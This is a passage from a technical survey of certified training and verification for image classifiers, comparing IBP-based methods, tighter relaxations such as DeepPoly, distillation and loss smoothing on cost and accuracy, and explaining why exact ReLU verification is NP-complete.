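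The size of the small box can be tuned. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained with a radius of 3/255 and gave the small box a tenth of that, so IBP covered a radius of 0.3/255. They also multiplied the bounds at every ReLU by 0.8 to shrink them. At 8/255, the best small box had 0.7 times the full radius, which is much closer to ordinary IBP. Each training step takes (M + 2)T, because the M attack steps take T each and the IBP pass that follows takes 2T.

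TAPS divides the network instead of the box. IBP bounds the first part, giving an interval for each neuron at the split. An attack then searches those intervals for the values that give the worst output from the second part. This avoids the error IBP would add in the second part, but keeps the error from the first. If we split the two-input example after its first affine layer, TAPS gains nothing, because the attack can choose y1 = 2 and y2 = 2 together and again finds 4.

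TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, so its cost depends on the number of classes, K:

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t)

Here t is the computation in an ordinary training step for the first part alone. IBP on that part takes 2t. An ordinary step for the second part takes T − t, and each of the K attacks repeats that computation M times and adds one pass to compute the loss. With ten classes and eight attack steps, a training step takes 10.8T if the second part accounts for a tenth of the network's computation, and 46T if it accounts for half. STAPS applies TAPS to the small box from SABR, and the attack that finds the box adds (M + 1)T.

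MTL-IBP is the simplest of the group. It computes the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss over the full box, and takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) × (attack loss) + α × (IBP loss)

This also takes (M + 2)T. The best weight α for CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so the larger radius again needed more IBP. Mao and colleagues found that at 2/255, lowering the share of IBP at first improves both natural and certified accuracy, but beyond some point certified accuracy falls steeply while natural accuracy keeps rising.

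### Measured times and accuracies

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with all of these methods in one code base, CTBench. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with each run on a single Nvidia L4 card.

| Method | Cost per step | Training time (seconds) | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | T | not reported | 91.3% | not reported |
| Adversarial (PGD) | (M + 1)T | 28,000 | 88.7% | about 0% |
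| IBP | 2T | 12,000 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 27,000 | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 24,000 | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 110,000 | 74.4% | 61.3% |
| STAPS | TAPS + (M + 1)T | 45,000 | 77.1% | 64.2% |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 36,000 | 78.8% | 64.4% |

The figure of about 0% for adversarial training is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

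Training with MTL-IBP took 10 GPU-hours. DeepPoly training without smoothing would take about 175 GPU-hours on the same type of card, even for CNN5, a far smaller network. Certifying the MTL-IBP network took 270,000 seconds, compared with 130,000 for the IBP network, which offsets part of the training time saved.

The formulas predict these times reasonably well for CROWN-IBP, which should take twice as long as IBP and took 1.9 to 3.0 times as long across the five benchmarks in CTBench. MTL-IBP also behaves as expected on the four benchmarks where Mao and colleagues used one attack step from each of three starting points. M is then 3, so the predicted ratio to IBP is 2.5, and the measured ratios range from 2.0 to 3.2.

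The prediction fails at 2/255, where the attack took eight steps from each of three starting points. With M = 24, the formulas predict that SABR and MTL-IBP take 13 times as long as IBP, but they took two and three times as long, so the formulas predict running time poorly when M is large. One likely reason is that they count every attack step as a full training step, although an attack needs gradients only for the image and not for the weights. Fixed overheads such as loading data also make up a larger share of a short IBP step than of a longer SABR or MTL-IBP step.

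TAPS took more than twice as long as STAPS, even though its formula has one fewer term, because of how each method splits the network. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best TAPS setting put five ReLU layers in the attacked part, while STAPS put only one there.

The next table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for the other four benchmarks. The MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3 are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

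| Dataset and radius | Standard (natural only) | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 98.2 | 99.1 / 98.4 | 99.2 / 98.5 | 99.1 / 98.5 | 99.2 / 98.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 98.7 / 93.6 | 98.7 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 54.3 / 35.4 |
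| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 28.6 / 21.6 | 30.6 / 22.3 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

Training with attacks is worth the extra time at small radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP gains 11 points of natural accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over IBP, but takes three times as long to train. At 8/255, it gains almost 6 points of natural accuracy, but the difference in certified accuracy is within the variation between runs. On MNIST, the methods have very similar accuracy, and IBP is by far the fastest. Some of the rankings could also easily change if the training were repeated. When Mao and colleagues used three random seeds at 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% certified accuracy and STAPS 63.96%.

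Certified training lowers natural accuracy substantially on every dataset except MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP classifies 78.8% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 91.3% for standard training, so it makes about two and a half times as many mistakes. Most of this loss comes from making the network's robustness provable, since adversarial training, which makes the network resist attacks without proving that it does, still reaches 88.7%. At 8/255, the best certified network gets 54.3%, which is 37 points below standard training.

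### Long schedules and slow growth of the radius

Certified training also takes many epochs. Mao and colleagues trained for 70 epochs on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 160 on TinyImageNet. For much of that time, the radius was still growing from zero to its full value. This took 20 epochs on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and 120 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

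The radius grows slowly to keep training stable. IBP intervals widen from layer to layer, and in an untrained network a large radius makes the output bounds so wide that they give the optimiser little useful information. According to Kaulen and colleagues, current schedules raise the radius exponentially for the first quarter of the growth phase and linearly after that, which keeps it very small at the start.

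The original IBP method needed a growth phase of hundreds of epochs. Zhang and colleagues tested growth phases of 30 to 120 epochs on a range of CIFAR-10 networks. With short phases and no ordinary loss in the mixture, IBP did not converge reliably on all of them. Later work shortened the growth phase by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from exploding, adding a penalty that balances active and inactive neurons, and placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, before each ReLU.

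Adversarial training can be much shorter, a difference that comparisons of compute per step leave out. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 30-epoch run gave 76.1% natural accuracy and 42.6% adversarial accuracy, while a 240-epoch run gave 78.7% and 35.9%.

There is little sign that the growth phase can be shortened further without worse results. When Kaulen and colleagues used an optimiser to set its length, the phase lasted 104 to 108 of 160 epochs in the best SABR configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, longer than Mao and colleagues had used. On TinyImageNet, however, SABR did better with a shorter phase than earlier work had used.

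### The cost of tuning

All the training times above are for one run with settings already chosen. Kaulen and colleagues measured how long it takes to choose them. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials. Each trial was a complete training run followed by a check with incomplete verifiers, and a program used earlier results to propose the next settings. These settings included the learning rate, the growth phase, the training radius, the strength of the attack and the weights in the loss. The table gives the total hours for all three searches, for CNN7 on Nvidia H100 cards, which are much faster than the L4.

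| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 96 | 318 | 227 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 159 | 457 | 297 | 340 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 758 | 1,568 | 1,495 | 1,577 |

The total is about 7,500 GPU-hours before any complete verification, and TinyImageNet accounts for 5,400 of them. Kaulen and colleagues had already reduced the computation by starting each attack from a single point instead of three. They also used batches of 512 images to make fuller use of the GPU, although their preliminary experiments suggested that large batches reduce accuracy. A user who needs only one network could run fewer trials, since 50 per search usually came close to the final result. Three hundred trials is not unusually many for the field, since the grid searches behind CTBench needed up to 250 evaluations.

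The searches found much better settings, particularly for older methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy rose from 67.6% in CTBench to 76.3%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.9%. Some of that gain may come from leaving out loss fusion. SABR's natural accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.2%, and its certified accuracy from 63.6% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, SABR improved from 30.6% to 42.1% natural accuracy and from 21.0% to 27.4% certified accuracy, a larger jump than most new methods have delivered. Some published differences between methods were very likely due to differences in tuning effort.

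These accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice that favors settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning, every method did worse at 2/255. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. The same bias affects CTBench, so it does not explain the improvement over CTBench, but a network tuned without the test images would lose somewhat more accuracy than the tables suggest.

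### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks keep most of their natural accuracy, but their robustness is hard to prove. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as the teacher of a certified network, the student. Both networks have the same architecture, and the teacher's weights stay fixed.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced AD-CERT, which changes only the attack half of the MTL-IBP loss:

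loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on a) + α × (IBP loss)

The teacher receives the unmodified image x, and the student receives the image a that an attack on the student found. Each network turns its logits into class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student thus learns to respond to an attacked image as the teacher responds to a clean one. The IBP half does not involve the teacher.

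In ordinary adversarial training with plain labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite. With a teacher, the best margin between two classes is finite and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the student's best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. The paper suggests that this finite target makes the loss smoother, which is plausible, but its experiments measure the resulting accuracy, not the smoothness.

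De Palma's earlier method, CC-DIST, matches the teacher and student networks at the features that feed the final classification layer. It compares the teacher's features with a mixture of the student's features under attack and the IBP bounds on those features, so the teacher also influences the certified part of the loss.

Distillation adds little computation to each training step. AD-CERT takes (M + 2)T + F, where F is one forward pass through the teacher, and CC-DIST needs only the part of that pass that produces the features. The formula excludes the time needed to train the teacher. AD-CERT mostly used ready-made teachers from CTBench, and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one took 28,000 seconds to train, nearly as long as a complete MTL-IBP run. A teacher can be reused for many students, so its training time matters less during a long search for settings.

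| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP (CTBench) | MTL-IBP (retuned by Kaulen and colleagues) | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The entries are again natural and certified accuracy in percent. AD-CERT certifies slightly more images than CC-DIST on all three benchmarks, but CC-DIST classifies more unmodified images correctly. When both methods used the same teachers, code and verifier, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points because CC-DIST reached only 59.8%, well below the 64.6% that De Palma published. The AD-CERT paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-DIST could narrow the gap.

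On TinyImageNet, careful tuning of MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy by more than either form of distillation did. AD-CERT had only light tuning, so full tuning might improve it too. That would take perhaps another 1,500 GPU-hours, if it takes as long as the three searches for MTL-IBP did.

Distillation recovers only part of the natural accuracy lost to certification. On unmodified images, the AD-CERT student is 9.5 points less accurate than its teacher at 2/255 and almost 20 points less accurate at 8/255.

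## Whether tighter bounds repay their cost in training

IBP's loose bounds take less computation than tighter bounds, and with ordinary gradient descent they often produce networks with higher certified accuracy on the same architecture. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss that training is supposed to lower.

### The paradox in measurements

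Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations on small networks. To measure tightness, they took one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify at each perturbation radius, and computed the area under each curve. They then trained networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same relaxation.

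The DeepZ relaxation bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, as Wong and Kolter's method does. The hBox relaxation treats affine layers exactly but encloses each unstable ReLU in a plain interval, as IBP does. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
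|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | out of memory |

IBP came first in five of the six comparisons. The exception was a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% of the images and IBP certified 40.4%.

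The hBox result suggests that the problem lies in the training process. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. Gradient descent nevertheless reached only 57.0% with hBox on the fully connected network, against 74.0% with IBP, even though the weights found with IBP would have given at least 74.0% with hBox.

Balauca and colleagues saw the same pattern when they certified every network with the same complete verifier, so that no training method benefited from matching the certification method. On CNN3, a tiny convolutional network with 5,000 to 7,000 parameters, IBP reached 77.2% and DeepPoly 66.7% for MNIST at radius 0.3. The gap was about one percentage point at the smaller radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

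### Why tighter bounds are harder to train with

One suspected cause is that the loss jumps. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. The value that enters the ReLU lies in [w − 1, w + 1]. For w between −1 and 1 the neuron is unstable, and DeepPoly's area rule picks slope 1 for the lower line if w is positive and slope 0 otherwise. The lower bound on y is therefore:

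1, if w ≤ 0

w, if w > 0

As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the network barely changes. The true minimum is 1 on both sides of the drop, and IBP computes it exactly.

Suppose we use gradient descent to minimize this bound, starting at w = 0.5. The gradient there is 1, so w decreases and the bound shrinks towards 0. Then one step takes w below zero and the bound jumps to 1, which the earlier gradients gave no sign of. The gradient is now 0, so training stops at a bad value.

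In a full network, such a jump can occur at any neuron where u and |l| become equal, and back-substitution carries it to the output. The loss is then also non-smooth, meaning it has no finite Lipschitz constant (the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input). Much of the theory showing that gradient descent makes progress assumes that this constant is finite.

hBox has a different jump. In the expression ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which always equals 0, hBox bounds the two terms separately while they are unstable. Its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, the terms cancel, and the bound leaps to 0.

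DeepZ has no jumps, yet it trains poorly too. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, which they define as how complicated the output bounds are as functions of δ, the distance the first layer's weights move along the gradient. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With DeepZ and DeepPoly, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on δ. The next affine layer adds many such fractions with different denominators, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies the degree of the polynomials.

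For L layers of M neurons each, counting affine and ReLU layers separately, the degree can reach:

2 × 3^B × M^(B+1), where B = ⌊L/2⌋ − 1

For a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case limit on the degree is 60,000, compared with 1 for IBP. Real networks may stay far below this limit. But functions of high degree can have many local minima, and gradient descent can settle in a poor one.

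IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither problem, which fits the table but is weak evidence on its own. Jovanović and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by deliberately loosening IBP's bounds. They widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount, which kept the loss continuous, and compared this version with slightly tighter ones that added jumps in the loss. At one level of widening, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. The version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, so its extra tightness outweighed the jumps. With 300 times as many jumps, certified accuracy fell to 24.9%.

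The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but no repaired version beat IBP. For instance, always using slope 1 in DeepPoly removes the jump in the one-neuron example but creates another where a neuron switches off. The lower bounding line allows negative values right up to that point, after which the output is exactly zero.

### Gaussian Loss Smoothing

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations alone and changed the loss. Their technique, Gaussian Loss Smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over randomly altered weights:

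L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + z)

Each entry of z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the sudden drop becomes a steep but continuous slope, and the smoothed bound has its minimum near w = 0.17. Gradient descent from w = 0.5 now stops at that minimum instead of continuing past the drop. If w is just below zero, descent on the smoothed bound increases it.

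Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. It also has a finite Lipschitz constant if the weights are bounded, and its local minima are shallower. These properties do not ensure that its minimum is in the right place. Smoothing leaves the bad minima in place if σ is too small and removes the good ones as well if σ is too large.

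On CNN3, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad minimum of the DeepPoly loss in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the plotted loss almost flat. But training worked best with values between 0.001 and 0.01, so such plots are a poor guide to choosing σ.

The average cannot be computed exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One is PGPE (Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration), a gradient-free method they used only on networks smaller than CNN5. It draws a random change z to the parameters θ, computes the loss at θ + z and at θ − z, and multiplies z by the difference. The sum of these products over many draws estimates the smoothed gradient. PGPE works even with bounds that have no usable gradient, such as those of α-CROWN.

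Most of the PGPE runs used 256 loss evaluations per step, or 128 pairs. The resulting gradient estimate can only combine those 128 random weight changes, while even CNN3 has thousands of weights, so progress is slow. In a separate test on MNIST, raising the number of evaluations from 256 to 1,024 increased training time from 304 to 1,192 GPU-hours and certified accuracy from 94.2% to 94.5%.

Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS), the method used in the DeepPoly runs on CNN5, averages two gradients. Training CNN5 on MNIST with DeepPoly and RGS takes about a fortieth of the GPU-hours estimated for PGPE.

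But RGS does not remove the jump in the one-neuron example. The gradient is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left, so any average lies between 0 and 1, and gradient descent still moves w past the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS cannot find the minimum of discontinuous functions in general. Where RGS helps, it probably does so by averaging out small local minima. Balauca and colleagues also leave open whether discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity account for the whole paradox.

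### Results on networks of the same size

The next table gives certified accuracy in percent for CNN3, with ordinary gradients and with PGPE.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

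When both are trained with PGPE, DeepPoly scores higher than IBP in every row, as one would expect if the shape of the loss had been limiting DeepPoly's results. But PGPE is a weak optimiser, and IBP scores three to four points lower with it than with ordinary gradients. A fairer comparison is between DeepPoly with PGPE and IBP with ordinary gradients. There, DeepPoly scores 0.3 and 1.3 points higher at the small radii and about three points lower at the large ones.

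RGS makes larger networks feasible. The next table gives certified accuracy in percent for CNN5 and its wider version. A dash marks a combination that Balauca and colleagues did not list.

| Dataset and radius | Network | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | wider CNN5 | – | 97.2 | – | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 | 45.4 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
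| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider CNN5 | – | 56.4 | – | 59.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN5 | 13.9 | 18.1 | – | 19.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CNN5 | 87.7 | 88.7 | – | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN5 | 29.1 | 29.6 | – | 25.3 |

At small radii, DeepPoly with RGS has the highest certified accuracy for each network. On the wider CNN5 for CIFAR-10, it leads MTL-IBP by three points in certified accuracy and has higher natural accuracy (72.6% against 70.6%). The lead in certified accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, because when De Palma repeated similar training six times on CNN7, the 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy was only about ±0.25 points.

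Smoothing explains less of this than the method's name suggests. On CNN5 for CIFAR-10, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients already beats plain IBP by almost eight points, so the paradox does not hold there. RGS adds less than two more points. The most likely explanation is that IBP's errors compound from layer to layer, which makes tighter bounds more valuable in deeper networks.

### Why tightness pays less at large radii

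DeepPoly with RGS loses its advantage at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy is almost four points lower than plain IBP's. When training started from IBP-trained weights, it reached 29.3%, barely above the 29.1% those weights already achieved. On MNIST at 0.3, the same approach raised certified accuracy from 87.7% to 88.7%, level with MTL-IBP.

Balauca and colleagues suggest that a large perturbation radius makes many more neurons unstable, and that a network then needs strong constraints on its weights before any verifier can certify it. Training with IBP imposes such constraints because IBP's bounds are so loose, while training with DeepPoly does not constrain the weights enough.

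CTBench's measurements agree with this. Mao and colleagues estimated the width of the best possible bounds as a fraction of the width of the IBP bounds. A fraction near 1 means that training has forced the network into a form where IBP is almost exact. At small radii, the networks with the lowest fractions had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, the fractions were much higher, and networks with similar fractions could differ widely in certified accuracy.

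In separate tuning searches by Kaulen and colleagues for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best final value of β, the weight of the tighter bound, was high at radius 2/255 and near zero at 8/255. They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled and that the original IBP method is still among the best choices there for users who want higher natural accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius.

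### A larger network with looser bounds

Comparing methods on the same network leaves out an option that most users have, which is to spend the computation on a bigger network. In CTBench, MTL-IBP on CNN7 reached 64.4% certified and 78.8% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That is five points more certified accuracy and six points more natural accuracy than DeepPoly with RGS on the wider CNN5. (Balauca and colleagues list 63.24% as the certified accuracy of this CNN7 and 64.41% as its adversarial accuracy. In CTBench, the first number is an older published result and the second is the certified accuracy, so the columns appear to have shifted.)

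The larger network also took far less computation to train, about 10 GPU-hours compared with about 700 on faster GPUs for the wider CNN5. On current evidence, a large network trained with bounds that are quick to compute is more accurate and takes less computation to train than a small one trained with tight bounds.

Tight bounds make better use of each parameter. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN5 with DeepPoly and RGS comes within about a point of plain IBP on CNN7, which has about 60 times as many parameters. The wider CNN5 beats that CNN7 result by more than three points. This could matter where the device limits the network's size. Balauca and colleagues mention aircraft control and embedded medical devices, where networks are often even smaller than theirs.

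DeepPoly's performance on CNN7 is unknown because training that network with it requires too much computation. On CIFAR-10, its lead over MTL-IBP grew from 1.1 points on CNN5 to 3.0 on the wider version, which is some reason to expect a benefit on CNN7. On MNIST, the lead shrank from 0.9 to 0.4 points, although there was little room left for improvement.

### What a comparison at equal GPU-hours would need

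A fair test would give each method the same number of GPU-hours, including tuning, on the same cards, with network size and number of epochs chosen separately for each method. One run of DeepPoly with RGS on the wider CNN5 takes about three times as many hours as Kaulen and colleagues needed for all 300 MTL-IBP trials on CNN7 at 2/255. Their H100 cards are faster than the A100s used for DeepPoly, so the total computation may be similar. An equal budget would therefore allow either a single DeepPoly run or hundreds of MTL-IBP trials.

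Existing comparisons don't equalise both tuning and compute across methods. Balauca and colleagues tuned the IBP-based methods extensively for each small network but mostly reused standard settings for RGS, which favours the IBP-based methods. But they also allowed DeepPoly with RGS about 350 GPU-hours on CNN5 for CIFAR-10, compared with a little over three for MTL-IBP, and its certified accuracy was 1.1 points higher. Kaulen and colleagues gave all methods the same number of trials, but CROWN-IBP used over three times as many GPU-hours as IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

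The test should also use the same complete verifier and time limit throughout, and count verification hours towards the total. The limit can be fairly short. When Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, verification of their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the set of best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy stayed the same. The comparison should cover whole sets of trade-offs, with settings chosen on held-out training images.

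Such a test would probably favour IBP-based methods today, though faster code for DeepPoly could narrow the gap.

### What networks can express under each relaxation

The experiments do not settle whether loose bounds limit certified accuracy however much training improves. The known theorems do not establish such a limit for IBP, although they do establish limits on which functions a relaxation can bound exactly.

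Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, restate a theorem from 2020 about IBP. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any positive tolerance, some finite ReLU network approximates the function so that its IBP bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range. If a classifier has positive margins throughout a set of boxes, choosing a tolerance below the smallest margin gives a network that IBP can certify on all of them. In principle, IBP can therefore certify as much as any other method. But the theorem does not guarantee that the network will be a practical size or that gradient descent will find its weights.

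No ReLU network can compute |x| in a way that lets IBP bound it exactly on every box. For the obvious construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), IBP gives an upper bound of 2 on [−1, 1], where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that, for piecewise linear functions of one variable, IBP can be exact for all those that never decrease, and DeepPoly can also be exact for all convex ones, including |x|.

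With two variables, every relaxation that treats each ReLU separately fails, even on a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. Take x1 and x2 in [0, 1] and write:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2. Adding x2 gives (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2, which can be as large as 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues show that no other ReLU network for this function avoids this looseness on all boxes, even with the triangle relaxation, the tightest relaxation of a single neuron.

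Multi-neuron relaxations, which describe several neurons in a layer jointly, can avoid it. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. A relaxation that includes this constraint gives an upper bound of x2 + (1 − x2) = 1, which is exact.

But multi-neuron relaxations also have a barrier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that every convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time fails on some network, by an arbitrarily large margin. In their example, the first part of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation reports a minimum of 0 or less when the true minimum is 1. Considering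 several layers together does not help in general unless the relaxation covers the full depth of the network.

They also prove that any continuous piecewise linear function, on any input region bounded by flat faces, can be computed by a network for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range beforehand and is no use as a verifier.

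These theorems have limited bearing on certified accuracy, because a certificate needs only a positive margin, not an exact one. They are more relevant in practice to how easily training can find a suitable network. Baader and colleagues show that, for convex functions of one variable, the triangle relaxation can be exact on exponentially more networks than DeepPoly can. They suggest that tighter bounds could lead to more accurate networks if training could use them effectively.

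Mao, Zhang and Vechev likewise propose training with multi-neuron bounds but leave practical algorithms to future work. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* noted in 2026 that IBP was still at the core of all recent leading methods.

PGPE could in principle already train with multi-neuron bounds, since it needs no gradients. The α-CROWN experiment gives a rough idea of how much more computation this would take. On an MNIST network with only 1,100 parameters, replacing DeepPoly with α-CROWN raised certified accuracy from 85.00% to 85.15%. Training time, calculated from the published time per epoch, rose from about 260 to 880 GPU-hours.

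## The time and memory needed to verify a trained network

However a network was trained, a verifier has to prove its robustness one image at a time, and this can take longer than the training. Mao and colleagues needed 75 GPU-hours to certify their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, compared with 10 to train it. Quick bounds settle only some images. For the rest, the verifier has to search through combinations of on and off neurons, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

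### Why exact verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfying one set of linear constraints produces an output satisfying another. For robustness, this means deciding whether the box of allowed inputs contains an image for which a wrong class gets the highest logit.

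A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and if a quick way of solving it would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Verification meets the first condition because running the network once shows whether a proposed image is a counterexample. To prove the second, it is enough to show that a known NP-complete problem can be expressed as a network, and Katz and colleagues chose 3-SAT for this.

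A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that are either true (1) or false (0) and a list of n clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Each clause becomes one ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

Here q1, q2 and q3 are the three terms of the clause, with "not c" written as 1 − c. The value of y is 1 if at least one term is 1, because the ReLU then outputs 0, and y is 0 if all three terms are 0. The network adds up the y values, so its output reaches n exactly when every clause is true. Proving that the output never reaches n is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

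Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude values such as 1/2. The neurons that Katz and colleagues add for this purpose do not work as printed, because they output 0 at 1/2 and the proof allows an output of 0. A simple fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0. This expression equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when the input is 0 or 1.

Because of this result, nobody expects a complete verifier that is fast on every network. Trained image classifiers may still be much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles. A single counterexample image is enough to show that a network is not robust, but no known form of proof is short for every robust network.

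König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, which took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. For ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 3/255, the three GPU-based verifiers together settled 2,364 of 2,500 cases, with 2,262 counterexamples and only 102 proofs. Most of the networks were not robust at this radius, but the verifiers also proved fewer than half of the 238 cases without a known counterexample. On MNIST, where far more of the cases were robust, they proved 2,180 of the 2,372 cases without a counterexample.

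### Bound, split and repeat

With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off. Within each combination, the network is a linear function that is easy to bound exactly, but checking every combination is impractical for all but the smallest networks. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs, which could in principle give 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90.

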